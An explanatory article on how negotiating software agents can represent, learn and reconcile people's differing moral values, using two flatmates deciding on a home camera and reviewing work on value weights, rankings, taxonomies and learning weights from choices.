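# How software agents acting for people with conflicting values can reach agreements that all of them can accept

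## What agents that make agreements for people have to achieve

Automated negotiation is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how programs can reach agreements with each other on behalf of people or organisations. It began in the 1980s and has mostly been applied to prices, schedules and scarce resources such as road space. In these cases people want different things, but their moral convictions are seldom involved. The problem is harder when two people rank moral values differently and their programs must still find an agreement both can accept.

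Two flatmates, Ruth and Daniel, might be thinking of installing a camera in their shared home. Ruth dislikes the idea of having a camera where she lives. Daniel wants to know who comes in, because somebody stole his bicycle from the hallway last winter. Ruth also wants to be safe, and Daniel doesn't want his evenings stored on a company's server, but they give these concerns different weight. Each of them uses a software assistant, and the two assistants have to agree on an arrangement. They could choose a camera in the living room, one that films only the front door, one that runs only while the flat is empty, or no camera at all.

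The two assistants are agents, software systems that make and answer proposals for a person without asking that person about each step. Ruth and Daniel are the parties, the people the agents act for. A neighbour whose door the camera would film is a third party, because the agreement affects her but no agent represents her.

A value is an abstract aim, such as privacy or safety, by which a person judges options. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which values guide behaviour but take their meaning from the context. For example, a camera may be acceptable at a front door but not in a bathroom. Two people can therefore disagree about how much a given camera harms privacy, which is a difference in value interpretation. They can also agree on that but differ over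 how much privacy matters relative to safety. A weight is a number that expresses how much a value matters to a person relative to their other values. A person's value system consists of their values, their interpretation of those values, and the weights they give them.

A norm is a rule that permits, requires or forbids actions for everyone in a system, whereas a value system belongs to one person. If the building forbids cameras on the stairs, Ruth and Daniel must both comply, whatever weights they give their values.

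### From helpful programs to bargaining ones

Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, observed that virtually everyone who studied groups of programs assumed that the agents' goals were identical, or at least did not conflict. They called this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it. One of their examples was an automated secretary that has to arrange a meeting time with another secretary, automated or human, while properly representing what its owner wants.

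Their mechanism is simple enough to run by hand. Each agent submits a list of the joint outcomes it is willing to accept. If one outcome appears on every list, it becomes the deal. If several do, a fair arbiter picks one. The agents must then carry out the deal. If no outcome appears on every list, each agent does whatever it would have done without a deal. Suppose Ruth's agent lists the door camera and no camera, while Daniel's lists the living-room camera and the door camera. The deal is the door camera, because it is the only outcome on both lists.

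Rosenschein and Genesereth also proved that a rational agent can always include the outcome it likes best on its list. They showed that if the other agents settle their offers in advance, it loses nothing by leaving out any lesser outcome that is no better than what it could get without a deal. If those agents also choose their offers rationally, every agent can safely leave out an outcome that is worse for everybody than some other outcome. In this model, a deal requires only that the same outcome appear on every agent's list.

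Rosenschein then moved to the Hebrew University and, with Gilad Zlotkin, shifted his focus from the agents to the rules under which they negotiate. His retrospective, *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, dates the arrival of mechanism design in artificial intelligence to their work of 1989. Mechanism design means writing rules so that self-interested players produce a result the designer wants. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, separated the protocol, which fixes the possible deals and sequences of offers, from the strategy that each designer builds into an agent. Their agents serve "truly distinct parties", and each has its own utility function, a measure of how good an outcome is for that agent. The design includes no measure of the common good, even implicitly.

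One example is a married couple who own one car and work in different places. For either of them alone, the best plan is to take the car. Together they do better if he drives her to work and then goes on to his own job, although this requires a detour he would not make if he were alone. Negotiation decides who takes on burdens like this detour.

What makes a protocol for such negotiations a good one? Zlotkin and Rosenschein list five attributes:

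- **Efficiency:** the agents waste nothing, so that no other deal would be better for one of them without being worse for another (economists call this Pareto optimality).
- **Stability:** no designer gains by secretly building an agent that departs from the recommended strategy.
- **Simplicity:** the agents need little computation and few messages.
- **Distribution:** the system works without a central decision maker.
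- **Symmetry:** no agent has a special role.

They would use these criteria to rate "the acceptability of one interaction mechanism over another". The criteria can conflict. When agents kept private how much their goals were worth to them, a strict mechanism was more stable and a tolerant one was more efficient. All five criteria concern either how the process runs or what its participants gain, so a protocol could fully satisfy all of them and still produce deals that an outsider would find appalling.

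### Agreement technologies and their five layers

Much of this work later came together under the name agreement technologies. Ossowski (2013), in *Agreement Technologies*, the handbook of the field, defines the subject as systems in which autonomous agents negotiate, typically on behalf of humans, to reach "mutually acceptable agreements". Ossowski traces the term to conversations that the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge had at a conference in 2004. Nicholas Jennings used it as the title of a keynote talk the following year. In 2007 Carles Sierra, working in a large Spanish project, named five areas of research as the field's building blocks. A European research network with the same name ran from 2008 to 2012 and brought together about 200 researchers from 25 countries, along with eight institutions from elsewhere.

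The programme kept the self-interested agents of the 1980s but studied them in open systems, where nobody knows at design time which agents will join, who built them or whose interests they will represent. Such agents cannot count on a shared protocol, or even a shared vocabulary. Sierra, Botti and Ossowski (2011), in *Agreement Computing*, therefore described computing in open systems as having two phases. The agents first generate an agreement and then execute it, and at any moment during execution one can check whether their actions satisfy the agreement.

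In the handbook's opening chapter, Ossowski, Sierra and Botti arranged the five areas as a tower in which each level supports those above it. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues, 2018) explains each level of the tower by its effect on the "space" of agreements, the set of all agreements the agents could reach.

Shared meanings form the bottom layer of the tower. Suppose Ruth's agent uses "recording" to cover any live picture, while Daniel's uses it only for saved footage. The two could then sign the same sentence but agree to different things. Semantic technologies align different agents' vocabularies so that the agents start from a common set of possible agreements. When the tower was proposed, Sierra and colleagues reported that no method for aligning vocabularies worked at scale, and that there were too many vocabularies, some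 of them too large, to align by hand.

Norms then remove some arrangements from the set. For example, the building's ban on cameras in the stairwell rules out every arrangement that includes one. Norms can also govern how the agents reach an agreement, for instance by giving each agent a day to answer an offer. The agents may also have to agree on which norms should apply.

Organisations further limit what agents can agree to by giving them roles that come with goals, capabilities and relations of authority. For example, if only the people named on the lease may approve wall fixtures, a subtenant's agent can propose mounting a camera on the wall but cannot approve it.

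The agents then use argumentation and negotiation to choose one of the remaining options. Sierra and colleagues thought negotiation was unavoidable here because agents built by different people are black boxes to one another. Ruth's agent cannot inspect the code of Daniel's agent to find out what he would settle for, so it can only make offers, give reasons and watch the replies.

Trust and reputation sit at the top and deal with what happens after an agreement is made. An agreement does not fully guarantee conduct, since a self-interested agent may break its word when it stands to gain. Daniel's side might also promise to switch the camera off at six and forget. Trust models record how agents have honoured earlier agreements, so that others can decide whether to make agreements with them again. Unlike norms, which apply beforehand, trust models respond to what agents have done. Their records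 can also lead to changes in the norms below them. If promises to switch off cameras keep failing, the flat may want a norm that calls for a shutter on the lens.

### Why acceptance seemed enough

No layer of the tower checks whether an agreement is decent. The layer of norms comes closest, but it accepts whatever norms it is given. A building committee can use it to ban filming visitors or to require filming all of them, and the layers above will work the same way in either case.

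The early programme required only mutual acceptance, largely because of how it had set up the problem. Each agent has its own utility function and there is no common one, so an observer can call one deal better than another only where every agent agrees, and acceptance by all is the strongest judgement the model allows. Mutual acceptance also mattered in practice, because nobody can force an agent to stay in an open system, and a deal that leaves the agent's owner worse off will not last. Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted rules that each member would follow out of self-interest, because only such rules keep working when newcomers arrive with their own goals.

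The applications also made it seem enough for agents to accept a deal. Billhardt and colleagues describe autonomous cars passing through a junction, people leaving a building in an emergency, fleets of ambulances, and taxis. In these problems, the main question is who gets something scarce and how fast. If an owner had moral objections to a deal, they would presumably be recorded in the agent's utility function, and the agent would then refuse.

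That last step takes a good deal of work, since somebody has to get the objections into the utility function. Batya Friedman, who founded an approach to technology called value sensitive design, raised the issue at an agent research conference. In *Agents of Value*, Friedman (2013) argued that an agent can act for others effectively and ethically only if it accounts in some meaningful way for what they consider important in life. She added that it is not at all obvious how to design such agents.

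Research on value alignment, which aims to make autonomous systems act in accordance with human values, picked up soon afterwards. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and found that publication began in earnest around 2015. They concluded that alignment is an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. A single researcher coded the articles, and the database search covered only English-language computer science papers, so the review is a better guide to how computer scientists discuss alignment than to what values are. Still, its definition of alignment includes conflict between groups, whereas the pioneers of the 1980s treated conflict as a matter of goals and costs.

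Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the smart-city article, applied the point to agreement technologies. They argue that agreements must remain aligned with ethical principles and moral values to be acceptable to the parties. They see two obstacles. People weigh values differently, and what a value means in a particular situation is hard to express in a form a computer can use. They propose value-aware agents, which represent human values explicitly and can reason with them.

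The older standard is still in use. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) complains that developers who build agents out of language models are reinventing existing methods, and urges them to adopt the established ones for negotiation, argumentation and trust. The complaint is fair, but Botti still defines agreement technologies only by mutually acceptable agreements, and developers who adopt the methods could easily adopt that limited standard too.

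### Three tests of an acceptable agreement

The demand that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make has two parts. The first is that a person's acceptance depends partly on moral values, so an agent that ignores them will accept the wrong deals. The second is that an agreement should respect ethical principles, which could apply even where both parties would be happy to ignore them. Lawyers have long distinguished between the parties' acceptance of an agreement and the other requirements it must meet. Roman law, as Casanovas recounts in *Agreement Technologies*, enforced an agreement between two people only if it fell under one of the recognised kinds of contract.

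It helps to keep three tests separate:

| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Does each party accept the agreement, judged by that party's own value system? |
| Shared principles | Does the agreement respect the principles that the parties hold in common? |
| Defensibility | Could the parties justify the agreement to the third parties it affects? |

Agents can accept an agreement that violates a principle shared by the people they act for. Suppose Ruth is two months behind with her rent. Daniel's agent offers to cover the debt if a camera can run in the living room and only Daniel can watch the footage. Ruth's agent adds up the gains and losses by her weights, finds the deal better than no deal, and accepts. But both flatmates believe, and told each other when they moved in, that anyone recorded in the flat should be able to see the recording. Ruth's agent calculated correctly,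 but a weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one issue make up for any loss on another, and people who hold a principle often refuse that trade.

An agreement can also follow the house rules and still fail one of the flatmates. Suppose a living-room camera runs all day, and the flatmates split the cost evenly and can both view the footage. This arrangement treats them alike and breaks no principle they share, but Ruth would still rather have no camera, so her agent would fail her by signing.

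Suppose the camera is now at the front door, pointing outwards. Ruth is content because it films nothing inside the flat. Daniel gets his view of the hallway, and both of them can see the recordings. But the camera also films the door of the neighbour opposite, with sound, every time she comes home. This deal may fully meet Zlotkin and Rosenschein's standard of efficiency, which compares only what the negotiating agents get. Ruth and Daniel can justify the deal to each other by saying that they both agreed to it, but that gives the neighbour no reason to accept it. Friedman's method would include her, because it calls for an analysis of indirect stakeholders, people whom a technology affects although they do not use it.

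Defensibility is a weaker requirement than consent. If everyone the camera might record had to agree, the neighbour and the postman would each become a party with a veto. The flatmates need only a justification that takes the neighbour's interests seriously, but they probably lack one, because a camera tilted down at their own doormat would serve Daniel nearly as well.

If Ruth cares about her principles and her neighbour, those concerns belong in her value system, and a faithful agent would turn down the rent deal and the outward-facing camera by the test of acceptance alone. Better models of people's values would catch many such cases. But the neighbour's protection would then depend on how much Ruth cares about her and on whether Ruth's agent has learned this, so the neighbour would have reason to want firmer protection.

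Each extra test removes options, and with enough principles and enough third parties there may be nothing left to agree on. The extra tests are also harder to apply than acceptance, which one can check, at least in principle, by asking Ruth and Daniel. To check shared principles, somebody must first write them down and establish that both parties hold them. Defensibility requires someone to speak for people who are not there.

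### Three routes to an agreement

Fabio Paglieri, in another chapter of the handbook *Agreement Technologies*, distinguishes being in agreement from having an agreement. Ruth and Daniel can have an agreement about a camera for years without being in agreement about privacy. Paglieri thinks some disagreement is desirable in the best-ordered society, which is a reason not to ask agents to remove it. How much they have to remove depends on how they reach an agreement.

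The agents can bargain over the option. Each person's value system then stays as it is, and the agents search the possible cameras for one that both sides prefer to no deal. Bargaining theory, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash in 1950, offers rules for choosing when several options qualify. Bargaining suits the test of acceptance well, but by itself it does nothing for the neighbour.

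The agents can instead merge the two value systems. A procedure combines Ruth's and Daniel's weights into a consensus value system, a single one for the household, and the agents choose the camera that ranks highest by it. This is too much work for choosing one camera, but the flatmates will also have to decide about a smart doorbell, a spare key and a lodger, and they could use the same value system for all of these decisions. However, the computed weights may represent a view that neither flatmate holds.

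Alternatively, the agents can apply the norms that bind both flatmates and then argue about what those norms leave open. Ruth's agent might propose a camera that runs only while the flat is empty, on the ground that burglars prefer empty flats. Daniel's agent could reply that the bicycle disappeared at night, while both flatmates were asleep at home. Ruth's agent learns something from that reply that it would not learn from a bare refusal, so the next proposal can be a camera that also runs at night and films only the hallway.

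## How a person's values are put into a form an agent can use

Ruth's agent has to compare cameras much as Ruth would, whether it bargains, merges value systems or argues from shared norms. To do this, it needs her value system in a form a program can use. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to represent a value system, including orderings of values, weights, preferences over whole alternatives, and taxonomies. The usual model uses weights.

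### Scores, weights and totals

Somebody first lists the values that matter for the decision, here privacy and safety, and each option gets a score on each value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) defines a value entirely by such scores. For every action, one function rates how praiseworthy it is to perform it and another rates how praiseworthy it is not to, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The two ratings distinguish duties from kindnesses. It is good to help after an accident and bad not to, whereas giving a stranger a present is good but not giving one isn't wrong.

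The last part of the model is the person's weights, which normally add up to 1. The agent multiplies each value's score by that value's weight and adds up the results. In the flat example, suppose each value is scored from 0 to 10, with 10 the best, and both flatmates accept the scores. Ruth weights privacy at 0.8 and safety at 0.2, and Daniel weights them at 0.3 and 0.7.

| Option | Privacy | Safety | Ruth's total | Daniel's total |
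|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recording | 0 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Recording only when the residents are out | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Front door only | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| No camera | 10 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Ruth's 6.2, for example, is 0.8 times 6 plus 0.2 times 7. She ranks the options in exactly the reverse order to Daniel, but the totals suggest that a compromise may be possible. If Daniel moves from his favourite to a camera that records only when the residents are out, he loses 0.3 points and Ruth gains 4.2. The model does not justify treating one of Ruth's points as equal to one of Daniel's, but each agent can tell which concessions lose its own side few points.

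When a decision unfolds over time, the agent scores each step. In the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the score of a car journey on a value is the sum of the scores of its road segments. This makes planning easier because the agent can weight each segment separately and add up the results. However, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that scores for single steps cannot easily express a wish to keep a promise. If Daniel promised to switch the camera off at six, recording at seven breaks his promise, but a score for what happens at seven will not reflect this unless the program has also stored the promise.

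### Weights need units

Suppose the agents score privacy from 0 to 20 and leave the safety scale unchanged. The privacy scores double to 0, 12, 14 and 20. With the same weights, Daniel's totals become 7, 8.5, 7.7 and 6, and his favourite is now the camera that records only when the residents are out, even though neither the cameras nor his opinions have changed.

Weights set a rate of exchange between two scales. On the original scales, Daniel's weights mean he would give up about 2.3 points of privacy for one point of safety. On the longer privacy scale, the same view would require weights of roughly 0.18 for privacy and 0.82 for safety. So it makes little sense to ask people how important privacy is to them, from 0 to 1, unless they know what a point of privacy stands for.

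Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the same warning with the example of a driver for whom efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, and a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The highway has the higher weighted total, −5.4 against −5.6, although it is slower and the driver cares more about time. If the model recorded time in units half as long, the time scores would double and the city route would have the higher total, −9.2 against −9.6.

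### Ranking values instead of weighting them

*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) argues that people find it much easier to rank aims than to justify weights such as 0.8 and 0.2. Its example is the accuracy and size of machine-learning models, but Ruth could easily have the same difficulty. She may be sure that privacy comes first but not know whether it counts four times as much as safety.

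A strict ranking of values requires only their order. The agent compares two options on the top value and looks at the next value only if the options tie. This is called a lexicographic comparison because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

*A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) uses rankings of values to choose norms for a border. One candidate norm lets everybody cross freely and promotes free movement. Six others, such as showing a passport or passing a security check, promote safety, and none is compatible with free crossing. If free movement ranks above safety, the method chooses the open border, however many norms promote safety. An earlier method by the same researchers turned the ranking into numbers, and they found that it could favour a value simply because more norms supported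 it, at the expense of the value people ranked highest.

In the flat, a ranking with privacy on top puts the cameras in the same order as Ruth's weights did, and one with safety on top does the same for Daniel. But the ranking doesn't show that Daniel's two best options are almost equally good for him. It also gives tiny differences too much influence. If two cameras score 7.1 and 7 for safety, Daniel's agent will choose the one with 7.1, even if that camera destroys privacy and the other hardly affects it.

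The usual fix is to treat small differences as ties. According to *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, the tolerance is typically 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 0.1 to 0.5 points in the flat example. But a tolerance can make an agent's preferences circular. For example, camera A might score 7 for safety and 8 for privacy, camera B 7.4 and 6, and camera C 7.8 and 4. With a tolerance of 0.5, A and B tie on safety, so the agent prefers A for its privacy. It prefers B to C for the same reason. But it prefers C to A, because their safety scores differ by 0.8, which is more than the tolerance.

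### Giving a value its meaning

Weights and rankings both depend on somebody being able to judge how a camera affects privacy. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) focuses on that judgement and represents a value as a taxonomy, a branching diagram that starts with an abstract label and ends in properties that a program can check. Privacy might branch into control over footage and freedom from being watched at home, and the second might end in the property that no camera points into the living room.

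Osman and d'Inverno give the example of uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who ask for help and never offer any. A community that supported older people rejected this meaning, since older people mostly ask for help, and took fairness to mean sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. Osman and d'Inverno added the new meaning as another branch of the taxonomy, and each community could then set the importance of the branches for itself.

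A weighted average is again used to measure how well a community lives up to its idea of fairness. In one example, the community scores 0.5 on a property with importance 1 and 0.9 on a property with importance 0.5. Multiplying each score by its importance, adding the results and dividing by the number of properties gives 0.475. The taxonomy holds much more information about what fairness means, but a good score on one property still makes up for a poor score on another.

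In this scheme users discuss the abstract labels and engineers write the properties, so errors can arise when the labels are translated into properties. The formula that Osman and d'Inverno print for balanced give and take requires a member's requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, and the score rises with the ratio, so the member who requests the most relative to what they offer would score best. Osman and d'Inverno plainly meant the opposite, but the single mothers would have to read the formula to discover the error.

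*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) turns values into goals that depend on the context. Gender equality, for example, becomes equal pay and advancement for equal work in the workplace, and an even split of the housework at home. An agent can fulfil such a goal to a greater or lesser degree. Instead of a weight, each value has a threshold, which is the lowest degree that satisfies the agent. The more a person cares about the value, the higher the threshold. If Ruth's thresholds were 7 for privacy and 5 for safety, only the front-door camera would satisfy both.

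Another version of *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* recommends one bounded scale for all values, from complete neglect to perfect compliance. This would settle whether privacy gets 10 points or 20, but somebody must still decide what counts as complete neglect. If it means a camera in the bathroom, all-day recording in the living room might score 5 for privacy instead of 0, and the other options 8, 8.5 and 10. Ruth's totals would then be 6, 7.8, 7.8 and 8, so she would appear almost indifferent between the last three options, which were up to 1.8 points apart on the old scores.

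### Different weights or different meanings

So far Ruth and Daniel have differed only in their weights, but their value interpretations could differ too. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, observe that many people associate security with gun control, while others associate it with having a gun to defend themselves. People from these two groups could give security the same weight and still want opposite laws.

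The same could happen in the flat. Suppose Ruth worries that a burglar could hack the camera and see when nobody is home, so she scores all-day recording at 3 for safety, while Daniel scores it at 10. Even with Daniel's weights, her total for that option would be 2.1 instead of 7. An agent that assumed shared scores would conclude that Ruth cares little about safety, when safety is why she objects. It would look for something to offer her in exchange, although a camera that never connects to the internet might resolve her worry.

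Several methods assume that people interpret each value in the same way. In their two models, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume near-consensus on what each value means and let only the weights vary, because they need common scores to compare one person's weights with another's. They name medicine as a field where such a consensus exists. The norm-selection methods of Serramia and colleagues also leave no room for personal interpretations, because they use a single set of judgements about which norms or actions promote which values.

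Taxonomies and goals can accommodate differences in people's values. Osman and d'Inverno hold that no universal taxonomy of fairness exists, and Montes and colleagues allow each agent its own goals for the same value. Even people in the same profession may hold different values. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, report that the values of firefighters in Costa Rica were categorically different from those of firefighters in Catalonia.

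Abia Alonso and colleagues think a method can combine personal interpretations that differ only slightly. When people hold opposite views, the combined interpretation may be one that nobody shares. They suggest splitting the disputed value, so that "security" becomes personal security and public security. Supporters of gun control would then give more weight to public security, and supporters of gun ownership more to personal security. This turns a dispute about a word into a difference in weights, which is easier for agents to handle. But the dispute may continue, because someone who believes that a gun at home endangers its owner will still disagree with supporters of gun ownership about how it scores on personal security.

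### Limits that a sum cannot express

Ruth's totals are 2 for all-day recording and 8 for no camera, so her agent would accept all-day recording if Daniel's help with the rent was worth more than six points to her. Giving privacy a higher weight would only raise the number of points needed. A red line is a limit that a party will not cross whatever is offered in return. A finite weight cannot represent a red line if the offers can grow without limit.

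*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses such a limit as an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any gamble with even the slightest chance of it is worse than every gamble without it. Standard utility theory excludes such outcomes by assuming continuity, which means that if someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a bad one, some gamble between the good and the bad must be as attractive as the middling outcome. When the bad outcome is infinitely bad, no such gamble exists, and the agent needs two numbers for each option instead of one. It first compares the chances of avoiding the disaster, and compares the ordinary totals only if those chances are equal.

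Taken literally, the axiom would make Ruth's agent nearly useless. It would refuse even a camera meant to run only in her absence, because any camera inside the flat might malfunction and film her at home. It would refuse whether the risk was one in ten or one in ten million. A cruder method would probably serve her better: the agent could discard every option that scores below 5 for privacy and apply the weights to the rest. This would rule out all-day recording, whatever the rent. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) describes a related technique, thresholded lexicographic ordering, which combines minimum levels on some aims with priority for another.

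Minimums can also lead to choices that no weighted sum would produce. Somebody who insists on 7 points of privacy and then wants as much safety as possible will choose the front-door camera. No pair of weights puts that camera first, because it beats having no camera only if the privacy weight is below 0.625, and it beats the camera that records when the residents are out only if that weight is above 0.667. The choice is still reasonable, since no other option is better on both values.

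### Values that resist comparison

Even with minimums, the model assumes that Ruth can always say which of two options she prefers or that she likes them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people sometimes cannot, because their values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. Their example is a person who can either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good. The researchers call this a preferential gap.

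A small improvement can distinguish a gap from a tie. If the two countries were exactly tied, a slightly higher wage abroad would decide the matter, but if there were a gap between them, the person would be as torn as before. Totals cannot represent a gap, because any addition to one of two equal numbers makes it larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people did have incomplete preferences, so the problem is not only theoretical.

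They recommend representations that keep such gaps visible, including ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose Ruth can say only that her weight for privacy lies between 0.5 and 0.8. At every weight in that range, a camera that records only when the residents are out scores higher than one that records all the time, so her agent can reject all-day recording without asking her. But it cannot tell whether she would prefer the first camera to no camera. At a weight of 0.5, that camera scores 6.5 and no camera scores 5, while at 0.8 the scores are 6.2 and 8. The agent would have to ask Ruth, and it would be of little use to her if it asked too often.

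Modellers can reply that the sum does not have to resemble Ruth's thinking as long as it reproduces her choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people may reach moral judgements quite differently, often by quick intuition. They hypothesise that the model can represent the outcomes of human deliberation precisely enough, but have yet to test this in real-world settings. This defence of a simplification is reasonable and may well hold for many everyday decisions, but it fails for anyone whose first choice is the front-door camera. When a person in a preferential gap is forced to choose, the model will represent them as having a clear preference.

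A model that matches a person's past choices may also predict new ones poorly. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a single measure of value loses the hierarchy among a person's values, and that future systems must be able to express why people value an outcome. Ruth might refuse a living-room camera because her guests have not agreed to be filmed, or because she dislikes having a lens pointed at her. Only the first reason also counts against a speaker that records conversations.

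Negotiation creates a further difficulty, because agents need to know how much a person would lose by a concession. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat two models of a person's values as equivalent if they put the options in the same order. Any privacy weight below one third puts the four cameras in Daniel's order. If he moves from all-day recording to recording only when the residents are out, he loses 0.3 points with a weight of 0.3 and 2.1 points with a weight of 0.1. Daniel's choices among these cameras fit both weights equally well, but an agent that used 0.1 would demand much more in return for this concession than one that used 0.3.

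## How an agent learns a person's values from choices

Even if Ruth could put numbers on her values, she would have to start again with every new kind of decision. Her agent could instead try to infer the numbers from what she does. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues published a method for this in February 2026. A program first uses comparisons made by experts to learn how options score on each value, then learns one person's weights from their behaviour.

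The researchers assume that everyone in a society interprets each value the same way, so the program has to learn the scores only once, and the experts don't have to repeat their work for each new user.

### From comparisons to scores

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to scores. Someone who cared only about privacy would always choose to have no camera. An observer could infer that this option is best for privacy, but would not learn how the other three compare. The method therefore uses comparisons between pairs of options, including poor ones, on one value at a time.

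An expert's answer is a number *y* between 0 and 1 that expresses how much better option *a* is than option *b*. It follows a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$y = \frac{e^{A(a)}}{e^{A(a)} + e^{A(b)}}$$

*A(a)* and *A(b)* are the two options' scores on the value, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give 0.5. In the flat, the front-door camera scored 7 for privacy and the camera that records only when the residents are out scored 6, so an expert who agreed with those scores would answer 0.73. Researchers usually read the result as the probability that someone prefers *a* to *b*, but here it measures the strength of the preference. The strength is needed because a weighted total depends on the size of the differences between scores, and an answer of "*a* is better" would give only their order.

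The program, a neural network, starts with arbitrary scores and puts them into the same formula to get its own answer, *p*. Its error on one pair, known as the loss, is

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The loss is smallest when *p* equals *y*. If the expert's answer is 0.73, for example, the loss is 0.58 when the program's answer is also 0.73, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 0.84 when it is 0.95. The program averages the loss over all the pairs and adjusts the network in small steps to reduce this average.

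Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that this works if the network can represent the true scores, training reduces the loss as far as possible, and a chain of comparisons connects all the options. The learned scores for those options then differ from the true ones only by a constant. This doesn't change how the options rank for Ruth, since adding 3 to every privacy score would raise all her totals by the same amount.

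The proof also requires exact answers, and hardly anyone can tell a preference of 0.73 from one of 0.78. The researchers suggest that people could instead rate each option on a scale, and the program could put the ratings into the formula, but this brings back the problem of units. Ratings of 4 and 2 give an answer of 0.88, but on a scale twice as long, the same opinion becomes 8 and 4, which gives 0.98. If people rated privacy on the longer scale and safety on the shorter one, the program would learn differences in privacy twice as large as they should be.

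### From behaviour to weights

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to earn as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. Here the program already has the scores, so it only needs to find the weights.

The program starts with a guess at how much weight the person gives each value. It predicts how someone with those weights would probably behave, assuming that better actions are more likely but not certain. It then compares how often each action occurs in each situation in the prediction and in the person's actual behaviour. If the actual behaviour achieves more of a value than predicted, the program raises that value's weight, and if it achieves less, the program lowers it. It then makes a new prediction and continues until the two sets of counts match as closely as possible.

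Suppose Ruth's agent starts by giving privacy and safety a weight of 0.5 each. The four options in the flat then have totals of 5, 6.5, 6 and 5. The agent predicts a 49% chance that Ruth would choose the camera that records only when the residents are out, a 30% chance that she would choose the front-door camera, and an 11% chance for each of the other two options. These choices would give her an average of 6.1 points for privacy and 6.0 for safety. But whenever the question has come up, Ruth has chosen to have no camera, which gives her 10 points for privacy and 0 for safety. The agent therefore raises the weight of privacy and lowers the weight of safety.

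### Firefighters and Shanghai roads

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, a firefighter works in a burning high-rise and chooses between actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. The simulation's 1,200 possible states differ in the intensity of the fire, the firefighter's health and other features. The two conflicting values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. Evacuating people from a fierce fire in an unfamiliar building scores well for proximity but may score badly for professionalism because it puts the firefighter's life at risk.

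The program learned the scores from 10,000 pairwise comparisons of action sequences. The researchers then tested the scores on 1,000 random pairs. The sequence with the higher learned score also had the higher true score in over 98% of cases, whichever weights the researchers applied. The program also recovered the weights almost exactly. For example, it found 0.201 and 0.800 for a firefighter whose true weights were 0.2 and 0.8.

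The other simulation uses a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, on which drivers choose routes according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. After 7,000 comparisons, the learned scores reproduced 100% of the preferences in the test. Learning these scores was fairly easy because the network received each segment's fuel use, discomfort and travel time as inputs, and the researchers had defined each value as exactly one of these quantities.

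Both simulations also made learning the weights easier than it would be in practice. The researchers gave the program each simulated person's complete policy, the rule that determines how the person acts in every state, instead of a sample of the person's actions. A real agent would have only the few dozen relevant decisions that Ruth has made. The simulated people also chose by weighted sums, so the tests show that the method can recover such weights where they exist, but not that real people have them.

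### When different weights produce the same behaviour

Even with complete policies, the program got some of the drivers' weights wrong. The table shows the clearest cases, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column shows how often the learned value system matched the true one on which of two random routes was better.

| True weights | Learned weights | Agreement on random routes |
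|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |

The driver in the first row does not care about sustainability, but the program gave sustainability a weight of almost 0.15 and still predicted this driver's routes perfectly. On this map, cars use less fuel on faster roads, so a route that saves time usually saves fuel too. The program can therefore move weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing the best route. Observing more trips on the same roads would not correct the error, because the predicted routes already match the real ones.

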